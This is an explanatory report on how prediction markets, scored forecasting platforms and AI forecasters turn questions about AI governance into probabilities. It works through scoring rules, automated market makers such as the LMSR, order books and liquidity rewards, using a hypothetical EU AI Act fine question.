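# Prediction markets and automated forecasting for AI safety and governance questions

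## From a question about AI to a published probability

A prediction market is an exchange where traders bet on future events by buying and selling contracts. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 20 cents usually is taken to mean that the traders collectively give the event a 20% chance. On other forecasting platforms, people enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the platform scores them once the outcome is known. More recently, companies have begun to sell probabilities that AI systems produce on request.

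People were betting on the choice of the next pope in 1503, and already considered it an old practice. Electronic prediction markets date from 1988, when the University of Iowa opened one on that year's US presidential election. Governments have often been hostile to prediction markets. In 2003 the US Department of Defense dropped a planned market on political events after critics called it "terrorism futures". But in October 2024 the American exchange Kalshi won a lawsuit against its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and relisted its election contracts. By January 2026, prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, according to *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander's column on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

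Sports made up 81% of that volume on Kalshi and 37% on its main rival, Polymarket. Alexander thought the markets lacked important questions, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race.

A policy analyst might ask, "Will a frontier AI developer be fined under the EU AI Act by 31 December 2027?" The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Before the question has a public probability, someone has to propose it, admit it to a platform, word it, fund it and forecast it. Later, someone has to resolve it, which means deciding what the answer was. How much to trust the probability depends a good deal on whether it came from trading or from scored forecasts.

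### What a price means

Suppose the contract on the EU fine trades at 20 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to collect 30 cents per contract on average, so she buys, pushing the price up until she no longer expects a profit. Someone who puts it at 10% sells. Under fairly mild assumptions about traders' attitude to risk, the price ends up near their average belief. Alexander argues in an older FAQ on his blog Astral Codex Ten that such prices should also be accurate. If a market were reliably worse than the best-known expert, anyone could profit by betting in line with the expert's opinion, and those bets would correct the price.

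Prices can also move within days of a governance event. After the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, the Polymarket price on Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that March.

This depends on traders having enough to gain from correcting a wrong price, and often they don't. Fees can cancel out small gains. Kalshi has charged a trader who accepts a standing offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at price P, or about 1.1 cents on a 20-cent contract. In a quiet market, the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell matters more. If those offers are 17 and 23 cents, neither a trader who believes the probability is 18% nor one who believes it is 22% has a reason to accept either offer.

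Thin trading leaves even large errors in place. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Futuur, a small exchange whose price implied a 25% chance that humans would reach Mars by 2024. The market held about $100, so correcting the price meant tying up $100 for a year to earn roughly $33, on a site that might fail in the meantime. Neither Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, nor anyone else corrected it.

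Money in a contract also cannot earn a return elsewhere. Say a year remains before the EU deadline, every trader is certain that no fine will come, and a savings account pays 5%. A "No" contract at 96 cents returns only 4.2% over the year, so nobody buys it, and the "Yes" contract can stay at 4 cents even though no one expects a fine. (This report's own calculation assumes no fees and a platform that pays no interest on stakes.) For rare events, which include much of what people in AI safety worry about, a four-point error can be larger than the true probability.

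Hedging distorts prices in a different way. A start-up that builds on the developer's model might pay 25 cents for a contract that it thinks has a 15% chance of paying $1. The extra 10 cents is an insurance premium, which the start-up accepts because the payout would come when it needed the money.

Sometimes a market's price is a good estimate of something other than what its title suggests. In November 2026, Polymarket's market on Venezuela's leader at the end of the year had Nicolás Maduro, the ousted president, at 93.8%, while a separate market on the "de facto leader" had the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, at 96.2%. Thin trading is an unlikely explanation for Maduro's price, since traders had put $99.9 million through that market. The Rio Times' *LatAm and Africa Prediction Markets, Week of 9 Nov* (2026) printed the 93.8% figure but declined to read it as a forecast of Maduro's return,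 because the market's rules were unusual.

### What a score rewards

A platform without trading needs another way to reward honest forecasts. The obvious scheme, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, fails because it can reward a dishonest forecast more than an honest one. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. Someone who forecasts a six at its true chance, 17%, averages 0.72 under this scheme, while someone who forecasts 5% averages 0.80.

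A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, define it by the condition S(p; p) ≥ S(p′; p), where S(p′; p) is the score that a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting p′. Forecasters therefore can't raise their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. If every other report gives a lower expected score, the rule is strictly proper.

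Two strictly proper rules are the most widely used. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher is better. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.204 if it doesn't. The table (own calculation) compares different reports by a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%.

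| Report | Brier if Yes / No | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Log if Yes / No | Expected log (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.250 | −0.693 / −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.210 | −0.357 / −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.250 | −0.105 / −2.303 | −0.765 |
| 99% | 0.0001 / 0.98 | 0.294 | −0.010 / −4.605 | −1.389 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r = p. The expected logarithmic score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is also highest only when r = p.

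The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules diverge near certainty. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while her logarithmic score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, and rescales the result so that a 50% forecast scores zero and a perfect forecast scores 100. On that scale, a 70% forecast scores about +48.5 if the event happens and −74 if it doesn't.

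The EU question can resolve "Yes" on any day but "No" only at the deadline. If a platform averaged scores only up to the day of resolution, a forecaster could gain by entering a high probability early and lowering it later. Metaculus therefore averages over the question's whole scheduled life and counts the days after an early resolution as zeros. In tournaments, Metaculus divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score relative to the others, and calls this "essentially proper" only for a sufficiently large number of independent questions. A tournament made up entirely of AI questions may not have many independent ones.

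### Where the numbers come from

Published probabilities come from four kinds of source. An automated market maker is a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The best known is economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Manifold, a site where people bet mana, a play currency they cannot convert into cash, fills each trade first from other users' standing offers and then from a formula. This formula is related to the LMSR but not identical to it. Manifold's *market details*, from its older documentation, describes a design that holds a weighted geometric mean constant.

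Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, in which traders post offers to buy or sell and the exchange matches them. Kalshi is a US exchange regulated by the CFTC, and Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, attribute the preference for order books to scalability, adaptability and regulatory fit. But each trade needs a willing counterparty, and a question that interests few people may have none.

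Metaculus scores its users' forecasts and involves no trading. It publishes a median of their probabilities, giving recent forecasts more weight, and by mid-2026 it had gathered over 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions. The think tank RAND has run a similar platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (the successor to INFER), with volunteers forecasting on questions meant for US policymakers. The Forecasting Research Institute's method is closer to a repeated survey than to an open contest. It puts its questions to invited panels of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with records of unusual accuracy, and reports the median answers.

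The newest source of probabilities is the AI forecaster. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes it as usually an ordinary frontier language model inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a team of ten professional forecasters had no statistically significant lead over the ten best bots. AI forecasters are attractive as much for their convenience as for their accuracy. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out, and prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions.

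### The EU question, step by step

Proposing the question costs almost nothing. Anyone can open it on Manifold, any logged-in user can submit it to Metaculus, and staff decide what to list on the two big exchanges. Occasionally someone pays for question ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, the organisers of the 2027 forecasting contest that Alexander's blog runs with Metaculus have set aside $10,000 for the best forecasters and $3,000 for the ten people who contribute most to a set of roughly 35 questions. The EU question would qualify, since its answer will be known by the end of 2027.

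Some platforms screen questions before admitting them. Manifold does not, though its moderators can unlist or cancel a market afterwards. On Metaculus, elected volunteers review submissions, typically within a week or two. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, they reject questions about individual deaths, most questions that could reward harmful acts, and any that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. Metaculus also tries to limit how many questions it approves so that each gets proper attention. Kalshi has to file a contract's rules with the CFTC before trading opens, and US law limits what it may list. A question about whether a company will be fined should pass all of these checks, although an exchange that depends on trading fees may see little reason to list it.

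The AI Act has no category called "frontier AI developer"; the nearest is the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The European Commission can fine such providers, and national authorities can fine companies for other breaches, so the resolution criteria have to state whether both count. They also have to state whether a fine counts on the day of the decision or only after an appeal. Metaculus asks authors to apply the "Clairvoyance Test", popularized by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, under which someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the criteria came true. Metaculus's example of a question that does not easily pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The question's author does most of this drafting unpaid, and moderators send back revisions.

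Someone then has to make forecasting worthwhile. On Manifold the creator pays, because the whole creation fee becomes liquidity, which is money for others to trade against. The creator gets less of it back the more the probability moves afterwards, and Manifold tells anyone who subsidises a market to expect a loss. Metaculus relies on prize pools, often backed by a partner organisation; its autumn 2026 cup offers $5,000 across all its questions. An order book can open without a subsidy, in which case losing traders pay the winners and the exchange takes a cut. Hanania's *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission* stresses that this makes trading negative-sum, which gives ordinary savers no reason to join. Sports fans trade anyway, but it is less clear who would trade on European enforcement decisions without being paid.

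The forecasts come from traders risking their own money, volunteers competing for points or prizes, panel members, or an AI system. An AI system lets the analyst skip most of the earlier steps, because she can type in the question, pay the company and get a probability the same day. She still needs to word the question carefully, or the system may answer a different one from the one she meant. Someone also has to record the outcome later for her forecast to become part of a track record.

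The last step is resolution, and platforms differ in who decides it. On Manifold the question's creator decides, and moderators overrule only in exceptional cases. On Metaculus only staff may resolve questions. Kalshi's staff apply the filed rules and the sources named in them. On Polymarket a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it in time. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. If the Commission and a developer reached a confidential settlement, and reports conflicted on whether it included a fine, Metaculus would probably resolve the question as "Ambiguous", its label for cases where the facts are unclear. If the EU had meanwhile replaced the Act with another law and the criteria did not cover this, Metaculus would be more likely to annul the question. It does not score forecasts in either case.

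A question can fail at any of the six steps, for largely unrelated reasons. For example, a larger subsidy won't get a question listed if the exchange is not allowed to list it, and careful wording won't attract traders to a question nobody wants to trade.

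## What an automated market maker can lose on one question

Suppose one lawyer has followed the European Commission's investigation of an AI developer and knows that a fine is likely, while everyone else is aware that they know little about it. On an order book, nobody has a reason to take the other side of her trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes this as a case where an ordinary market cannot acquire what the one informed person knows.

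An automated market maker trades even with people who know more than the current price reflects, so the sponsor who funds it should expect to lose money to them. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) treats this loss as the cost of gathering information for a better forecast. Few sponsors would accept an unlimited loss. The main attraction of the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is that the sponsor can calculate the maximum loss before the market opens.

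### Prices and the cost of a trade

The LMSR began as a way for many people to share one scoring rule. The sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. Each person who does so receives the logarithmic score of their new report and pays the score of the report they replaced. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) points out that the scores of the reports in between cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last report and the first, however many people trade.

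Traders don't have to think about scores, because the same mechanism can sell ordinary one-dollar contracts. Chen and Pennock describe it with a cost function, which records how much traders have paid in total, given the contracts they hold. If q_i is the number of contracts held on outcome i, the LMSR's cost function is

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(q_i / b)

where b is the liquidity parameter. A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the derivative of the cost function:

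p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b)

These prices always add up to 1, so traders can read them as probabilities. Buying one contract on every outcome costs one dollar, which is what the set will pay.

On a Yes/No question that opens at 50% with b = $100, the price depends only on how many more Yes than No contracts traders hold. Reaching 60% takes a difference of 100 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 40.55 contracts. A trader who buys them pays 100 × ln((1.5 + 1)/2) = $22.31, or about 55 cents each (own calculation, ignoring fees, like the other worked figures below). She makes $18.23 if the answer is Yes and loses $22.31 if it is No.

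Both amounts are 100 times the change in the logarithmic score between a 50% forecast and a 60% forecast. If she believes the probability is 60%, she expects to gain $2.01. Buying more would reduce that gain because each further contract would cost over 60 cents. Gu and colleagues describe this as the classical guarantee of automated makers, under which a forecaster who moves the price to her own forecast earns an expected profit equal to her edge in accuracy.

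### The sponsor's loss

When outcome i occurs, the sponsor pays one dollar on each contract that traders bought on it, having already collected the cost of all the trades. With a superscript 0 for the opening position, the loss is

(q_i − q_i⁰) − (C(q) − C(q⁰))

Taking logarithms in the price formula gives b ln p_i = q_i − C(q). Substituting this into the loss, once for the closing position and once for the opening one, leaves

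loss = b ln(final price of i / opening price of i)

If trading lowered the price of the outcome that occurred, the logarithm is negative and the sponsor makes a profit. The worst case is a final price of 1, which costs the sponsor b ln(1 / opening price). If n outcomes open at equal prices, each price is 1/n and the maximum loss is b ln n. For b = $100, the maximum loss is $69.31 on a Yes/No question and $230.26 on a question with ten possible answers.

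*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) derives the same maximum loss, b ln n, by treating the worst case as an optimisation problem. It also describes a market maker from the same family whose loss has no limit, so setting prices by formula does not by itself cap the sponsor's loss.

Chen and Pennock help explain this limit by showing that the LMSR trades exactly like an imaginary risk-averse investor. She has negative exponential utility and accepts any tiny bet that leaves her expected utility unchanged. Each Yes contract she sells increases what she would lose on Yes, so she asks more for the next one. A risk-neutral investor would have no reason to raise her price, so traders who knew the answer could buy any number of contracts from her at 50 cents.

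The limit also holds only if losing traders pay what they owe. Hanson warns of traders who play "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt" and default when they lose. Markets usually guard against this by requiring traders to deposit their maximum possible loss in advance.

### Rare events and the opening price

Many questions about AI catastrophes would open far below 50%. If a question opens at 2% with b = $100, the sponsor can lose $391.20 if the answer is Yes but only $2.02 if it is No. Suppose that 2% is the true chance and that trading moves the price to 1 or 0, whichever is correct, before the market closes. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $391.20 + 0.98 × $2.02 = $9.80, but the sponsor has to be able to cover a loss about forty times as large.

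Hanson's general result is that, when trading reveals the answer and the opening probabilities are correct, the sponsor's expected loss is b times the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p_i ln p_i. Sponsors minimise the loss they expect by opening at the probabilities they believe. The table (own calculation) shows what they would lose with other opening probabilities.

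| Opening price | Loss if Yes | Loss if No | Expected loss if the true chance is 2% | Expected loss if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $690.78 | $0.10 | $13.91 | $69.17 |
| 2% | $391.20 | $2.02 | $9.80 | $40.94 |
| 10% | $230.26 | $10.54 | $14.93 | $32.51 |
| 50% | $69.31 | $69.31 | $69.31 | $69.31 |

Opening at 50% gives the smallest worst-case loss, but if the true chance is 2%, it costs seven times as much on average as opening at 2%. Most of that money would go to the first trader who noticed the price was wrong. Opening too low can be just as expensive. A sponsor who believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and opens the market at that price expects to lose 79 cents. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $69.17.

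Before opening a large market on a rare event, it seems worth paying a superforecaster for an hour's work rather than relying on a guess by whoever wrote the question. A sponsor of many such questions has even more reason to be careful, because one catastrophe could trigger the large loss on all of them at once.

Trading that only partly settles a question costs the sponsor less. Hanson notes that the expected payment is then proportional to the fall in entropy from the first report to the last. Suppose the 2% market will close after an expert inquiry that has a one-in-five chance of raising the price to 10% and otherwise lowers it to almost zero. The expected loss is $3.30 (own calculation). If the market instead stays open until everyone knows the answer, the sponsor can expect to lose the other $6.50 of the $9.80 as well, and the final price may only repeat the news. A sponsor can avoid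 this extra loss on an election by closing the market before the count, but can't close a market on a catastrophe just before it happens, because a catastrophe has no scheduled date.

The low expected loss also buys less depth than one might expect. When the price is 2% and b = $100, a trader can double it to 4% by spending $2.06. Moving it back to 2% requires spending $69.31 on No contracts. A trader who believes the true chance is 2% expects to make only 63 cents on that purchase, a return of 0.9%, and may have to wait years for it. A journalist who sees a price of 4% might therefore be seeing the effect of one person's $2 bet.

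A larger b makes this harder. For the move from 2% to 4% to cost $100, b has to be about $4,850, which raises the expected loss to about $475 and the worst case to about $19,000 (own calculation). A foundation might readily pay $475 but find it awkward to hold $19,000 in reserve.

### Constant-product makers

Manifold's formula is a variant of one from cryptocurrency exchanges. In the simplest version, the sponsor puts $100 into a pool, which turns it into 100 Yes and 100 No contracts. When a trader spends money on Yes, the pool turns that money into equal numbers of Yes and No contracts, keeps the No contracts, and gives her enough Yes contracts to leave the product of its two holdings unchanged. The price of Yes is the number of No contracts divided by the total number of contracts in the pool, so it rises as Yes contracts become scarce there.

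This design behaves almost exactly like the LMSR near 50%. To move the price from 50% to 60%, a trader pays $22.47 for 40.82 contracts, compared with $22.31 for 40.55 contracts under an LMSR with b = $100 (own calculation). But its worst-case loss is the entire $100 deposit, compared with $69.31 for the LMSR. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a $100 pool that holds 10 Yes contracts and 1,000 No contracts after traders have bought Yes. The price is then about 99%. If the question resolves Yes, the pool is worth $10, and it would be worth less if traders had pushed the price closer to 100%.

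The $100 pool puts more money at risk than the LMSR, but it is also much deeper near certainty. Moving the price from 99% to 99.9% costs a trader about $2,166 in the pool and only $230 with the LMSR. The added depth makes extreme prices harder to reach, whether they are mistaken or correct.

The simple pool can use a sponsor's whole deposit only when a question opens at 50%. Shabashev explains that to open at 33%, a sponsor with $100 can put in 100 Yes contracts but only 50 No contracts, and is left holding the other 50 No contracts as an unintended bet. Manifold avoids this by holding constant a weighted mean, x^p × y^(1 − p), where x and y are the numbers of Yes and No contracts in the pool and p is the opening probability. The pool can then open at any probability with equal numbers of both, and the whole deposit goes towards liquidity.

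If a sponsor deposits $100 in this weighted pool at a price of 2%, a trader can double the price for $1.44. If the answer is Yes and traders push the price up to 99%, the sponsor loses almost the entire deposit. If the answer is No and traders stop at 0.1%, the sponsor loses $5.85 (own calculation). The sponsor could in theory lose the whole deposit on a No, but only if traders pushed the price extremely close to zero. A small sponsor may prefer the $100 cap on a Yes to the LMSR's $391.20, but the market is thinner and the usual loss on No is larger than with the LMSR.

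Shabashev gives three reasons why consumer platforms prefer constant-product designs to the LMSR. The first is that the LMSR's single number b sets both the depth and the maximum loss, which makes it hard to choose for thousands of user-created questions. This is fair, although the deposit in a constant-product pool has a similar double role and is mainly easier to explain. The second is that extreme prices are expensive to reach under the LMSR. If anything, this favors the LMSR, since near-certain prices are more expensive to reach in constant-product pools. The third is that users find contracts that pay one dollar easier to understand. A market maker using Chen and Pennock's cost function also sells such contracts, so a website could show users the same thing under either formula.

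### Liquidity that grows with trading

With both designs, the sponsor must choose the depth before knowing how much interest the question will attract. Every modest bet on a popular question moves the price sharply if b is too small, while if b is too large for an obscure question, the few traders can barely move the price and the sponsor risks more money than necessary. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) designed a market maker whose depth increases as people trade. They show that, for any starting liquidity, there is a range of final positions in which the market maker profits whatever the outcome.

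A simple version of the idea replaces the fixed b in the LMSR with 5% of all contracts outstanding. The count starts with a notional 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts, so b begins at $100, and the sponsor can still lose at most $69.31. Once traders have bought 4,000 contracts on each side, b is $500, and the sponsor has collected $277.26 more than she would have to pay on either outcome (own calculation).

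That profit comes from a surcharge. At even odds, Yes and No each cost 53.5 cents, so traders pay almost $1.07 for a pair that will pay $1. The surcharge has the same effect as a gap between buy and sell offers on an order book, because a newcomer who puts the chance between 46.5% and 53.5% gains nothing by buying either contract. For rare events, the surcharge is smaller in cents but larger relative to the price. When the underlying probability is 2%, it adds about half a cent to a Yes contract worth two cents.

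The sponsor profits only if many people trade on both sides, and a question about European enforcement might never attract that many traders. If the lawyer from the opening example is the only trader, the sponsor can lose almost as much as with a fixed b. Liquidity-sensitive market makers seem best suited to a platform that opens many questions without knowing which will become popular.

### Choosing when the loss falls

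A limit on the sponsor's total loss does not determine when the sponsor loses money or at what prices. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) addresses that question, starting from the fact that a market maker's quotes change only when someone trades. When news moves the fair probability from 50% to 55%, the market maker keeps selling contracts below their fair value until traders have bought enough to raise the price to 55%. The sponsor loses a little on each such correction.

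The pool value V(p) is what the maker's contracts are worth when the fair probability is p and traders have already corrected the price. The pool is worth nothing once the answer is certain, so the maker's total expected loss equals the pool value at the opening price. For the LMSR, this is b times the entropy, which matches Hanson's result. For the constant-product pool, it is 2L√(p(1 − p)), where L is the square root of the product of the pool's holdings.

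The rate of loss at any moment depends on the curvature of V and on how strongly the fair probability moves:

rate of loss = −½ × V″(p) × G(p)² / h(t)²

G(p) describes how much news moves the probability at each price level, and h(t) describes when news arrives, with smaller values meaning faster arrival. Moallemi and colleagues call a maker uniform if it loses the same fraction of its pool value per unit of information at every price. For a given G, they find such a maker by solving G(p)² V″(p) + βV(p) = 0, with V equal to zero at both ends and β a constant. They prove that this design minimizes the worst-case rate of loss relative to pool value. It also gives outside investors in the pool no reason to withdraw at particular prices.

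Which maker is uniform depends on the kind of question. If evidence accumulates as a series of independent clues, the simple constant-product pool is uniform. If the answer depends on whether a running total finishes above zero, as with the score in a match or the margin in an election, the uniform maker's pool value at price p is the height of the normal curve at the point with probability p below it. If a constant-product pool is used for the second kind of question, its relative rate of loss is 2.4 times as high at a price of 2% as at 50% (own calculation from the paper's formula), and this ratio grows without limit as the price approaches zero.

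Losses can also be uneven over time. In the running-total model, a uniform pool that the sponsor leaves alone takes half its expected loss in the last quarter of the time the question is open (own calculation), when the forecast may no longer be useful. Moallemi and colleagues show how to change the timing of losses by adding or withdrawing liquidity.

Suppose a sponsor has $400 and is willing to lose $100 on average over a year. To lose it at a constant rate, she puts $200 in the pool at the start and keeps the rest in reserve, then reduces the liquidity to 71% of its starting level after six months and 50% after nine. One front-loaded schedule puts in the whole $400 at the start and cuts liquidity to 31% by mid-year. The expected loss by then is $67, compared with $50 at the constant rate. A policy analyst who needs a forecast for a decision in June would probably prefer the front-loaded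 schedule, even though it leaves little liquidity in the autumn.

The sponsor can get this control only if she knows how the probability will move, and she often won't. Moallemi and colleagues assume that it moves continuously until a fixed resolution date, and they leave fitting G and h to real market data for later work. An AI catastrophe could take the price from 2% to 100% in an afternoon, on any day of the year. If the opening price were right, the total expected loss of a pool that the sponsor leaves alone would still equal its opening value, but she could learn little from the careful schedule about when she would lose the money.

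Chen and Pennock prove more generally that, among makers with the same worst-case loss, none is deeper than another at every price. Extra depth near 50% therefore means less depth at some other prices, and vice versa. The table compares four makers scaled to have equal depth at exactly 50% (own calculation). The quadratic rule applies the same shared-scoring idea to a version of the Brier score, and the uniform maker is the one for running totals. The expected loss assumes that 2% is the true chance and that trading reveals the answer.

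| Maker | Worst case, opening at 50% | Cost of moving 50% to 60% | Loss on Yes / No, opening at 2% | Expected loss, opening at 2% | Cost of moving 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, b = $100 | $50.00 | $22.00 | $192.08 / $0.08 | $3.92 | $0.24 |
| Uniform maker | $63.66 | $22.25 | $328.90 / $1.17 | $7.73 | $1.40 |
| LMSR, b = $100 | $69.31 | $22.31 | $391.20 / $2.02 | $9.80 | $2.06 |
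| Simple constant product, L = 100 | $100.00 | $22.47 | $700.00 / $14.29 | $28.00 | $6.13 |

At 50%, the four rules are nearly interchangeable for traders, and the quadratic rule has the smallest worst-case loss. At 2%, the quadratic rule's low cost is misleading because a trader can double the price with 25 cents. For each dollar a trader must spend to make that move, the sponsor expects to lose about $16 under the quadratic rule and between $4.50 and $5.50 under the other three. For a question about a rare catastrophe, choosing among those three is mostly a decision about how much depth to buy, and the sponsor could get a similar result by scaling any one of them up or down.

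## Order books and paid liquidity for AI questions

An order book needs no sponsor, because traders set the prices through their offers. Each offer, called a limit order, specifies a number of contracts and a price, and stays on the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. The highest offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask.

Suppose a trader offers to buy ten Yes contracts on the EU fine at 35 cents each. Anyone who owns Yes contracts can sell to her at that price. Polymarket (2023) explains that a second trader who offers to buy ten No contracts at 65 cents each can also trade with her, even if neither of them owns any contracts yet. The exchange collects $3.50 from her and $6.50 from him, creates ten Yes and ten No contracts, and gives her the Yes contracts and him the No contracts. The traders' stakes cover every payout. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark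 note in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets, that whoever creates a market on Polymarket therefore risks no money.

Polymarket relied on automated market makers until 2022, when it moved to an order book. Under the earlier system, users could deposit money in a question's pool for a share of the trading fees. Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, compared what these depositors earned with what market makers earned on the order book. Traders had usually left the pool holding mostly worthless contracts by the time a question resolved, and these losses consumed most of what depositors could have earned. Some depositors protected themselves by adding money just before a trade or withdrawing it before resolution. Providing liquidity on the order book was significantly more profitable, but the comparison covers different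 periods, and Polymarket was also paying rewards to market makers on the order book.

The losses alone would explain why Polymarket changed systems. According to Feil and Nendel's *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), the main advantage of an order book is that liquidity providers can revise or cancel their offers when news arrives. The price can then change without a trade, so they avoid the loss that an automated market maker takes on each correction.

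But nobody has to make an offer, so the book for an unpopular question may be empty, or it may contain a bid of 2 cents and an ask of 60 cents. A website that displays the midpoint would show a 31% chance, though nobody has offered to trade anywhere near that price.

### What a market maker stands to lose

Professional market makers fill this gap when they expect to profit. They post a bid and an ask and try to earn the difference, called the spread, but they can lose money to traders who know more than they do. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the standard account to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, in which the spread compensates market makers for these losses.

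In a simple version, some traders know the answer and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker who wants to break even sets her ask at the probability of Yes given that somebody has just bought, and her bid at the probability of Yes given that somebody has just sold. The table (own calculation) lists the resulting prices and shows how quickly the spread can widen.

| Probability before the trade | Bid / ask if 10% of traders know the answer | Bid / ask if 50% know |
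|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0¢ / 55.0¢ | 25.0¢ / 75.0¢ |
| 20% | 17.0¢ / 23.4¢ | 7.7¢ / 42.9¢ |
| 2% | 1.6¢ / 2.4¢ | 0.7¢ / 5.8¢ |

Questions about when an AI company will release a model may be close to the right-hand column, because its employees can know the date. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, even if it is bad for other traders. That seems right for the insider's own trade. But if market makers respond by bidding 8 cents and asking 43, outsiders with weaker but useful evidence can no longer trade on it.

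A contract that pays $1 if a 2% event happens is worth about 2 cents, so a spread of 0.8 cents is 40% of the price. Dubach collected Polymarket order-book data for two months for *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* and found much wider spreads on low-probability outcomes, which fits this pattern if the spread is measured relative to the price.

Public news creates a similar risk. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 contracts on the EU fine at 17 cents and sell 1,000 at 23. The Commission then announces a decision that raises the fair price to 95 cents. If a faster trader buys all 1,000 contracts before the market maker can cancel her offer, she loses $720. At a profit of 3 cents per contract, she would need to trade 24,000 contracts to earn that back (own calculation).

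Feil and Nendel work out how a market maker should set her prices when she cares about the risk of the contracts she holds as well as her profit. If she holds many Yes contracts, she becomes keener to sell than to buy, since each will be worth either a dollar or nothing at resolution. In their simulations, this strategy greatly reduced her risk and gave up little expected profit compared with a strategy based only on immediate profit. They assume that the probability moves continuously until the question resolves, so their model leaves out the sudden announcement that costs her $720.

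### Who pays for standing offers

Exchanges pay market makers to accept some of this risk. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each market that offers rewards has a daily pool of money, a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint. The exchange samples the book once a minute at a random moment and gives each qualifying order the score

contracts × ((v − s) / v)²

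where v is the maximum distance and s is the order's actual distance from the midpoint, which ignores orders below the minimum size. Sports markets can also apply a multiplier during a game. If v is 3 cents, an order 1 cent from the midpoint scores four times as much per contract as one 2 cents away.

Polymarket then adds up each maker's scores on the two sides of the book and normally counts only the lower total. Makers who quote on only one side can still score at a third of the normal rate if the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, but outside that range they earn nothing. Each maker's share of the total score, averaged over the day's samples, determines her share of the pool. The exchange pays each maker at midnight UTC, even if no one has accepted her offers.

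In a hypothetical $30 daily pool with two market makers, one offers 200 contracts on each side at 1 cent from the midpoint and the other offers 400 on each side at 2 cents. The first receives $20 and the second $10 (own calculation). If a bad announcement cost one of them $720, the loss would equal 24 days of the entire pool.

The scoring works poorly for rare events. If the midpoint is 2 cents and v is 3, an offer to sell at 4 cents, twice the midpoint, still earns a reward. The maker must also post a bid to qualify. Selling 200 contracts at 4 cents means risking $192 to collect $8, so the reward may have to cover most of the cost of tying up her money.

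In 2023 the rewards came from the organisation behind the UMA cryptocurrency. Polymarket later paid for them itself and chose which markets received them. By April 2026, it let anyone sponsor rewards on any market. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who funds ten days of rewards by depositing $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day. Sponsors earn nothing from this. Van Haaster notes in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* that they also can't withdraw the money if they misjudge how much interest a market will attract.

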